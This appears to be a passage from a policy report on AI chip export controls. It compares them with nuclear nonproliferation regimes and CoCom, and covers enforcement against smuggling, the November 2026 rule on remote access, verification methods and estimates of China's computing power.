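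The rule gives governments a reason to cooperate, because officials reviewing a licence will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. But the exemption for American companies also makes the rule look like a commercial measure. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said the rule would do more harm to telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own chips than to firms that rent from American cloud companies.

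### China's counter-leverage

China can restrict rare earth exports to punish countries that join a supplier coalition. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

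In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. That October it added five more and extended its controls to some foreign products containing Chinese material, much as Washington does with chips. The two governments then agreed to suspend their newest restrictions. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says that China's controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the trade war.

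The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Chinese control | Position |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |

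Beijing has also warned of countermeasures if Washington goes ahead with the November rule on remote access.

China can put economic pressure on a single member of a coalition, as it has on Japan. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japan for military purposes after Prime Minister Takaichi suggested that an invasion of Taiwan might draw in Japanese forces. China had also restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 (Liu, *China bans certain rare earths and other exports to Japan*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% to 13 tonnes, according to Japanese trade figures cited in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) reported that by October, Japanese officials feared a yttrium shortage could disrupt chipmaking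 and asked the United States to help persuade China to relent.

China was punishing Japan for its position on Taiwan, but it could use the same method in response to Japan's controls on chipmaking tools. A coalition that asks a member to give up sales to China should therefore be ready to share mineral stockpiles with it. CoCom had less need for such protection because its members depended far less on Soviet goods.

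### Why friends build substitutes

A country may build its own version of a technology even if its supplier has never cut it off. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and let anyone use a civil signal for free, though it deliberately made that signal less accurate until May 2000. European governments worried that Washington might degrade or deny the service in a crisis. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary wrote to European defence ministers to object to their plan for a separate satellite navigation system, Galileo. President Chirac of France warned that Europe risked becoming a vassal, and ministers released the money to develop Galileo in March 2002.

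Galileo began its first services in December 2016, after long delays, and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020. Europeans had free access to GPS the whole time. China invested in Galileo in 2003, had little influence over the project, and concentrated on its own system, BeiDou.

Europe already had rockets and satellite makers, whereas no ally could quickly replace Nvidia or TSMC. Allies that fear being cut off from AI are therefore more likely to make smaller changes first. Governments can pay for domestic models, manufacturers can design American parts out of their products, and companies can keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve. Even partial substitutes reduce Washington's leverage the next time it wants allies to cooperate.

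### Would a nuclear-style bargain for chips be fair?

A supplier coalition would be easier to sustain if the countries that buy chips also gained from it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that followed safety and security rules for training leading models. A new international agency would shape the rules and check compliance.

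The agreement would develop in stages. Companies would first register each chip and report every transfer. Audits and a continuous record of who was responsible for each chip would follow. Manufacturers would later build security features into the chips, such as location verification. Members would not withhold chips from countries that stayed out until the last stage, and those countries could regain access by complying.

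Belfield argues that controlling the supply of AI chips would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. The best AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips when he wrote, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected.

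Countries that don't make chips are being offered less than the nuclear treaty offered. The treaty promised them help with reactors that many couldn't have built alone, and each also gained its neighbours' promise not to build a bomb. Under Belfield's plan, a country would have to regulate AI and track its chips in exchange for the right to buy them, a right most countries already have. It would also gain some assurance that others weren't training dangerous models in secret. But few countries could afford such training, and most care more about running good models cheaply.

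Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could look like an unfair division between haves and have-nots, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He expects countries to join anyway to keep their access to chips, which relies more on pressure than on a fair exchange. Washington has since undercut that incentive. In 2026 it gave the UAE's government licence-free access to chips in a bilateral deal and let Chinese companies apply for H200s. It did not require certification by an international agency in either case.

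A better offer would include protection against arbitrary cutoffs. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply for political reasons. Chip-making countries could similarly guarantee a reserve of computing time and publish the grounds on which they may refuse a sale. Without such guarantees, countries that comply would still have reason to build substitutes.

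### Signs that a coalition is coming apart

Trade figures can give an early warning that one member is replacing another as a supplier. This is probably happening if its sales to the target country rise soon after the other member imposes controls. Officials should compare sales of competing products, since a rise in sales of a product only one country makes may just be stockpiling.

Exceptions for the leading country's own companies are another sign. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, has complained that Washington wants to block European machines while letting American firms sell AI chips to China. Members may also start to negotiate separately with the target. In late November 2026 the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers jointly declared that it was important to consult each other about export controls. That same month France's trade minister said that "all European Union instruments remain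 available" if the MATCH Act passed, which suggests that allies are considering how to defend themselves against Washington as well as Beijing.

For AI, the Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better model than CoCom, whose members shared an enemy and relied on American protection against it. The five places that matter most in chipmaking don't see China the same way, but they may be able to agree on a short list of machines and services to control, and promise not to take orders that another has refused. The United States would have to accept comparable limits on its own chip sales. It can probably force the Netherlands to comply for a while without such a bargain, but that would give Dutch and other allied companies a strong reason to remove American technology from their products.

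## Checking end use and catching evasion

When BIS grants an export licence, it relies on the buyer's promises about where the goods will go and how they will be used. Most enforcement work comes afterwards, when officials have to find the buyers who broke those promises.

### After the licence

American exporters have to keep records of controlled sales for five years and produce them when BIS asks. In principle, an auditor can follow a chip through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs to the building where it should be. But Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to one of many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates paper checks as weak on their own, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. The original seller is liable for a later diversion only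 if it had "knowledge" of it. The law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge and forbids sellers from deliberately avoiding finding out.

BIS also sends officers to visit buyers, either before it issues a licence or after delivery. It stations only about a dozen such officers abroad, and in China they need the commerce ministry to arrange each visit. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a buyer on its Unverified List if the buyer's government delays a visit for 60 days, and on the Entity List after 60 more days, which gives Beijing a reason to let the officers in.

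A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose civil fines of twice the value of the sale and bar a company from handling American exports. Punishment tends to come late. In July 2025, about four years after the last of the sales in question, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had bought under other names.

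### How nuclear inspectors count

The IAEA's inspectors check nuclear plants much as auditors check a bank. For each part of a plant, they compare the operator's books with their own measurements and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspections. Its benchmark is a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount needed to make a first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses.

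If nobody has removed anything, the MUF should be zero, but no measurement is exact. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1%, or 80 kg. Inspectors who relied on that balance alone and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it exceeded about 260 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities. At large plants, inspectors therefore take balances more often and watch the routes by which material could leave.

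Iraq exposed a more basic weakness in inspections, which before 1991 covered only the material it had declared, at agreed places. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there and at secret plants elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a rushed plan to extract bomb material from its declared reactor fuel between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the plan, and inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council then uncovered the whole programme.

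The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to add to their ordinary inspection agreements. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including centrifuge manufacture and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can enter any building there on two hours' notice. They can also visit other locations on 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. In 2003 such wipes in Iran picked up highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Much of it turned out to have come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts.

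### The Khan network and its middlemen

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, supplied those parts. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and copied its centrifuge designs. He then built up Pakistan's enrichment programme with equipment from European companies. From the late 1980s he used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

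A. Q. Khan's associates divided Libya's order among workshops in several countries. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge components, Turkish companies supplied motors and electronics, and a South African company built piping. Bukhary Syed Abu Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, coordinated much of the work, and goods passed through there under false descriptions. The Malaysian company said it thought its parts were for the oil and gas industry. A licensing officer who looked at one shipment would have seen a plausible industrial order from a plausible trading company.

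Governments also chose to watch when they could have intervened. Dutch authorities suspected Khan in 1975, but former prime minister Ruud Lubbers later said the CIA had asked them to leave him alone so it could follow him. American and British intelligence eventually recruited sources inside the network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over evidence against its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him.

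Informants and a cooperative customer therefore exposed the network, after ordinary licensing had missed it for more than a decade. Chip smugglers use similar middlemen, but their job is easier in that a smuggled server works once someone plugs it in, while Libya needed thousands of matching parts and never got a working enrichment plant. But so few companies design the best AI chips that investigators can start from those companies' sales records.

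### How many chips reach China illegally

In 2025 Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because the estimate relies heavily on press reports of individual deals and on judgement about how many deals went unreported. A developer with 140,000 of these chips in one place could train a leading model, but smuggled chips reach many buyers in small batches.

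The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on contracts and company filings, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the reported price of about $489,000 for a server with eight B200 chips, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips.

Production figures give only a loose upper limit on how many chips evade export controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Most chips in the last group are probably in legal use.

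By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars of chips, according to Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In a Texas case, prosecutors alleged that a group exported or tried to export $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and that workers relabelled some of them with an invented brand name. One businessman pleaded guilty. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people over shipments, including about 400 A100s, that a company sent through Malaysia and Thailand. The company called itself a realtor but sold no property. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers worth about $390 million.

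The 2026 indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, including an executive, is the most worrying case for inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that the group had already sent the real servers to China when inspectors came, so it showed the inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

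### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, is under criminal investigation in the United States. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing signs of possible chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments' statement announced no charges.

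Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had sent chips to China. AP reports that it has now hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

Megaspeed promised its census 17 months after the inspectors' visit, which suggests that a single visit did not settle where all the chips were, though none of this establishes that they went to China. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. She also cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which requires no smuggling.

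### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In June 2026, BIS guidance confirmed that selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world already required a licence (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the same subsidiary. The rule that took effect on 19 November addresses this in several steps.

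1. **The trigger.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China.
2. **Adding up.** Capacity counts together if several data centres share work as a single system. Renting through an intermediary counts too, as does using the chips to train or supply models for covered companies.
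3. **The exporter's duties.** The exporter has to find out how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers have to warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence.
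4. **The data centre's duties.** A data centre that starts renting to covered companies above the threshold needs a licence, even though its chips haven't moved. The rule treats the change of use as a transfer.
5. **The deadline.** Data centres that were already providing this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.
6. **The exemption.** No licence is necessary if the chips only run a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

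BIS will review licence applications case by case. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips there without a licence under the rule.

The threshold works better against training than against running models. If a customer spreads one training run over several data centres, their capacity counts together because they work as a single system. But a customer can answer users' questions by running separate copies of a model in unconnected data centres, each below the limit. The recommender exemption is also hard to police, because the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

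Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to impose all of this. The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, and BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the authority. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't define "remote access" or identify the existing prohibition that makes a licence necessary for data centres after 90 days. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

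BIS also says that a 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals when a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. According to an article in National Law Review, this surprised much of the industry, which had believed that renting was legal. Punishing companies that acted on that belief would be unfair and would discourage them from sharing their records. Congress should settle the question with a law that applies to future rentals.

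### What technical checks can add

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware-related checks by how close they are to use. Those available now mostly rely on records and visits, while those that would monitor computation inside the chip still need years of research.

| Check | What exists now | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| On-site count | Visits by BIS officers, who compare serial numbers | Accredited private auditors; routine tests that chips work |
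| Chip registry | Companies' own sales and inventory records | A central register of every chip's owner; random recalls |
| Location check | A prototype for the H100; optional Nvidia software | A legal requirement for exported chips |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Built-in keys and counters designed for other purposes | Secure meters and off-switches |

A random recall would make replicas much less useful. BIS would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a company has diverted 5% of its chips, 60 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has diverted 1%, BIS needs about 300 requests for the same chance. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so sending a few away should not disrupt them much. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can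 recognise a replica.

Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer is inconclusive, because a congested network also causes delay. A smuggler could defeat the check by extracting the chip's key and using it in another device in Singapore, or by taking control of the server.

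Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. That is cheap, given that one B200 server sells for nearly half a million dollars in China. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips. But the checks start only after someone installs the chips, so they can't detect theft in transit, and they don't show who is renting a chip that is where it should be.

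Tamper-resistant hardware could do more. One design puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to record the chip's work and erase its own keys if someone breaks in. In another, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip stop it working unless the owner keeps renewing a licence. Nobody has manufactured either design and tested it against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before such chips are widespread. Importing countries may also refuse to buy chips that the US government can switch off.

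### Counting chips and knowing what they compute

Unlike plutonium, chips leave no traces for inspectors to find years later, and a small data centre is hard to find even while it is running. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s, which use 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. A thousand chips need cooling equipment like a hospital's, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container.

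Controls on training last less time because inspectors can't find every cluster of 100 chips. If a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today needs a sixth as many chips each year as the year before, the controls would last about 1.3 years instead of 3.9.

Counting new chips as they leave the factory is more promising, as Barnett argues. The START I treaty is a precedent. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to stay permanently at certain missile sites and examine every vehicle large enough to carry a missile (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). But such access depends on continued consent, and Russia stopped allowing inspections under a successor treaty in 2022.

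Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they are being used for. A cloud company can use billing records to estimate a customer's total computation, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. It can also look for signs of AI training in power use and network traffic. Software has identified training from these signals with 95% accuracy, but only when customers were not trying to disguise it. A customer can also split a large job among several providers so that no provider sees all of it.

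One proposed check would have developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, so that inspectors could rerun a short stretch and check that the result matches. Researchers have not yet made this secure against cheating, and it would not detect training runs that the developer hid. Nuclear inspectors rarely have to establish what material is being used for, because an undeclared stock of bomb-grade material is itself a violation, whereas a permitted number of chips in a permitted building may still be used for forbidden work.

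Nuclear verification combines a state's declarations with a search for anything it left out, and this approach carries over well to large data centres and new chips. BIS should start with a chip registry, random recalls and location checks, which it could introduce within about a year. It should also pay for informants, who exposed Khan when paperwork checks did not. For several years, checking what chips compute will depend on the cooperation of cloud companies. Until better hardware exists, governments should not sign agreements that rely on verifying the purpose of every large computation.

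## Judging whether denial worked and what it cost

A control works if its target ends up with less of a capability, or gets it later or at greater cost, than it would have without the control. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, so evaluators have to estimate it.

France's hydrogen bomb shows how hard it can be to judge whether denial worked. France first tested one in August 1968, a few years after the United States refused to sell it a supercomputer for the work. One could call the refusal a failure because France got the bomb, or a success because France took eight and a half years to get there from its first atomic test, longer than any of the other four nuclear powers of the time. But French scientists didn't settle on a workable design until 1967, so a faster computer might have saved them little time. The refusal also helped persuade the French government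 to start Plan Calcul, a subsidised programme to build French computers.

Numbers that are easier to collect can mislead. A rise in smuggling cases may mean that more goods are leaking or that investigators have become better at finding leaks. Low sales can have causes other than denial. Tom's Hardware blamed the early lack of H200 deliveries on contradictory orders. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad.

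The strictness of a rule also doesn't show whether it worked. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing sales of the H200 narrows the performance gap between restricted and permitted Nvidia chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Their calculation covers the chips China is allowed to buy, which can differ greatly from the chips it has.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored acquiring nuclear weapons, 17 that launched weapons programmes and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs.

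Kennedy's forecast is a poor estimate of what would have happened without nonproliferation policy, so the difference between the forecast and the outcome is a poor measure of what that policy achieved. According to Asterisk, the forecast came from a secret Defense Department study that expected eight more states to have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. Forecasters of the time tended to assume that a country able to build the bomb would build it, so part of the difference reflects their mistake about what governments wanted.

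In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Scott Kemp, a former State Department science adviser, studied the history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly any state could make the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that suppliers could control. Fourteen countries had done so with very few people and little equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Some countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a nuclear weapon.

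Kemp's history makes it unlikely that lack of technology explains why most capable states have stayed non-nuclear since the 1980s. But it doesn't measure how long the controls delayed the states that did try to build weapons. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back, and says technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse. A control can therefore delay a badly organised programme even if it hardly slows a well-organised one.

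### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

The political scientist Nicholas Miller studied a different tool, the threat of sanctions. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against such programmes credible. But when the United States imposed sanctions, they rarely stopped a programme.

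Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains this as a selection effect. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend on American trade and protection, so they drop the idea before starting. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and ignore the sanctions. An evaluator who counts only imposed sanctions will find two failures and no successes, even though the threat of sanctions prevented eight of the ten possible programmes.

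He examines South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. His statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 supports the claim that states more dependent on the United States were less likely to start one. But many of those states also had American protection, which gave them less reason to want a bomb, and the norm against acquiring one was growing in the same decades. The statistics can't fully separate these influences.

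The selection effect gives little reason for optimism about chip controls. China already had a large AI industry when the controls began, so the threat of sanctions came too late to deter it from starting one. The threat might still deter a smaller country that relies on American chips from helping a Chinese company evade the rules.

### Whether civil help spreads weapons

If denying technology prevents proliferation, supplying it should encourage proliferation. Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors increased the risk of proliferation.

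But a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil help. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) also points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller therefore looked only at countries with reactors. The table gives his annual probabilities for 1954 to 2000 and the number of programme starts they imply.

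| How one defines a nuclear energy programme | Chance of starting a weapons programme, with energy programme | Without | Implied starts, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor in operation | 0.17% a year | 0.25% a year | 1 | 14 |
| Power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% a year | 0.20% a year | 4 | 11 |

Counting reactors under construction moves three starts from one column to another and reverses the result. Miller reports that neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and that controlling for wealth, industry and security threats doesn't reveal a clear link either. With only 15 starts in half a century, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

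Miller's explanation for the weak link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is useful beyond nuclear technology. A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also brings inspectors and foreign contractors who may notice a secret project, and it gives suppliers something to withhold. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so a country that cheated risked losing its electricity supply as well as its trade.

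Chip sales could give the United States similar leverage, because buyers need replacements every few years. But a reactor sold for electricity doesn't produce a bomb until its owner takes further, detectable steps, whereas an AI chip is useful for military research as soon as it arrives. Selling chips would make sense only if the leverage outweighed that immediate help. Beijing's efforts to move its companies onto domestic chips suggest that it wants to limit that leverage.

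### CoCom and Soviet computers

CoCom's effect on Soviet computing is hard to separate from that of Soviet planning. At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers first delivered in 1965. Soviet factories began producing the copies around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

The embargo probably accounts for some of that seven-year lag, since it kept Soviet factories from freely buying Western machines and manufacturing equipment. But copying would have caused some delay anyway, because engineers can't begin until they have the original. Soviet industry also lagged in consumer goods that no embargo covered. The scale of Soviet theft is better evidence that the controls had some effect. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about a large programme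 for stealing Western technology. The Soviet Union would have had less need for such a programme if it could have bought what it wanted. This indicates that the embargo made Western technology harder to get, but not how many years it delayed Soviet industry.

The cost to the United States is better documented. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by the US National Academies, estimated that American national security export controls cost the economy $9.3 billion in 1985, about 0.2% of its output, and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs. Only $1.4 billion of that came from lost sales to the Soviet bloc, while $5.9 billion came from lost sales to other Western countries, because customers there could avoid American licences and resale restrictions by buying from non-American suppliers.

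The estimate relied partly on companies' own reports of lost orders, and exporters have an interest in making controls look expensive. It also covered rules that the United States applied alone, not just CoCom's. Still, the split between the two kinds of lost sales suggests that a government that counts only the sales it forbids will miss most of the cost if friendly customers start to avoid its products.

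### What happened to American satellite makers

The same thing happened to American satellite manufacturers after March 1999, when the United States began treating commercial communications satellites as munitions. Congress had ordered the change because it worried that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, the American share of the world market for these satellites fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The association estimated that the manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

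These figures overstate what the controls did. The comparison starts four years before the rule changed, so it includes any earlier decline. Telecoms companies also cut their orders after the crash of 2000, and European manufacturers were merging to form stronger competitors. Customers worldwide bought only about 20 large satellites a year, so a few orders could shift market shares considerably.

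The behaviour of particular buyers is more convincing evidence. The French company Alcatel Space developed satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and customers launched several of them on Chinese rockets. The controls had given Alcatel a reason to stop buying from American suppliers, while China kept its launch business. Congress might have avoided much of this damage by controlling only the technical help that had worried it.

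### How much computing power China has

Chip controls are easier to judge than CoCom because outsiders can estimate computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that computing power is the right measure because the controls are about AI, not semiconductors as such. Researchers usually express it in H100-equivalents, converting each chip's speed into a number of Nvidia H100s.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers measured cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the power supply and the chips from that. They then checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. According to Epoch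 AI's *Our latest work*, Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

A comparison of two sites can't establish a national gap, because one country may spread its chips among more buildings. Estimates for all of China vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do. A colleague's separate count of chip supplies gave 2.7 million. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the first estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. With the author's plausible range of 10% to 30%, the total could be anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

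The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a higher figure of 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. This figure includes smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. American-designed chips would account for about 65% of the 2027 total.

Even the higher figure for today is small compared with new production elsewhere. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026, and Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but Huawei's are much less powerful. The Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's two most powerful models, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

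High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Huawei has been using up stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile runs out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, so the shortage is good evidence that at least one control is limiting how many chips China can make.

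Loosening the export controls would quickly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. On Epoch AI's figures, those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

### From fewer chips to weaker models

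Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed the leading models by an average of about four months since January 2026. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but every leading model on Epoch AI's index has still been American. RAND expected the American advantage in total computing power to matter more, because it affects how widely a country can use AI.

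The seven-month gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Epoch AI's series starts after the first of them and so has no earlier gap for comparison. American companies also spend much more than Chinese ones. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American technology companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and China's major ones about $102 billion (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). American developers would therefore probably be ahead even if everyone could buy the same chips.

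A rough estimate from these figures is that the controls add about three months to the American lead. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training computation at 16-fold, which corresponds to a lead of about ten months under the formula from Ho and colleagues that relates computation to capability. If Chinese companies could buy as much computing per dollar as American ones, the advantage would be closer to the 7.5-fold ratio of investment, and the lead would be about seven months.

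The three-month estimate could be too low, because Chinese companies might invest more if they could buy Nvidia's best chips, or too high, because much of the investment goes to things other than training. Chinese developers may also be making up part of the delay caused by the controls through distillation.

Access to foreign chips seems to matter a great deal to some developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A forecast from inside a company targeted by the controls is unusual and valuable evidence, but this one assumes a complete loss of access, and the sources may have wanted to influence the policy.

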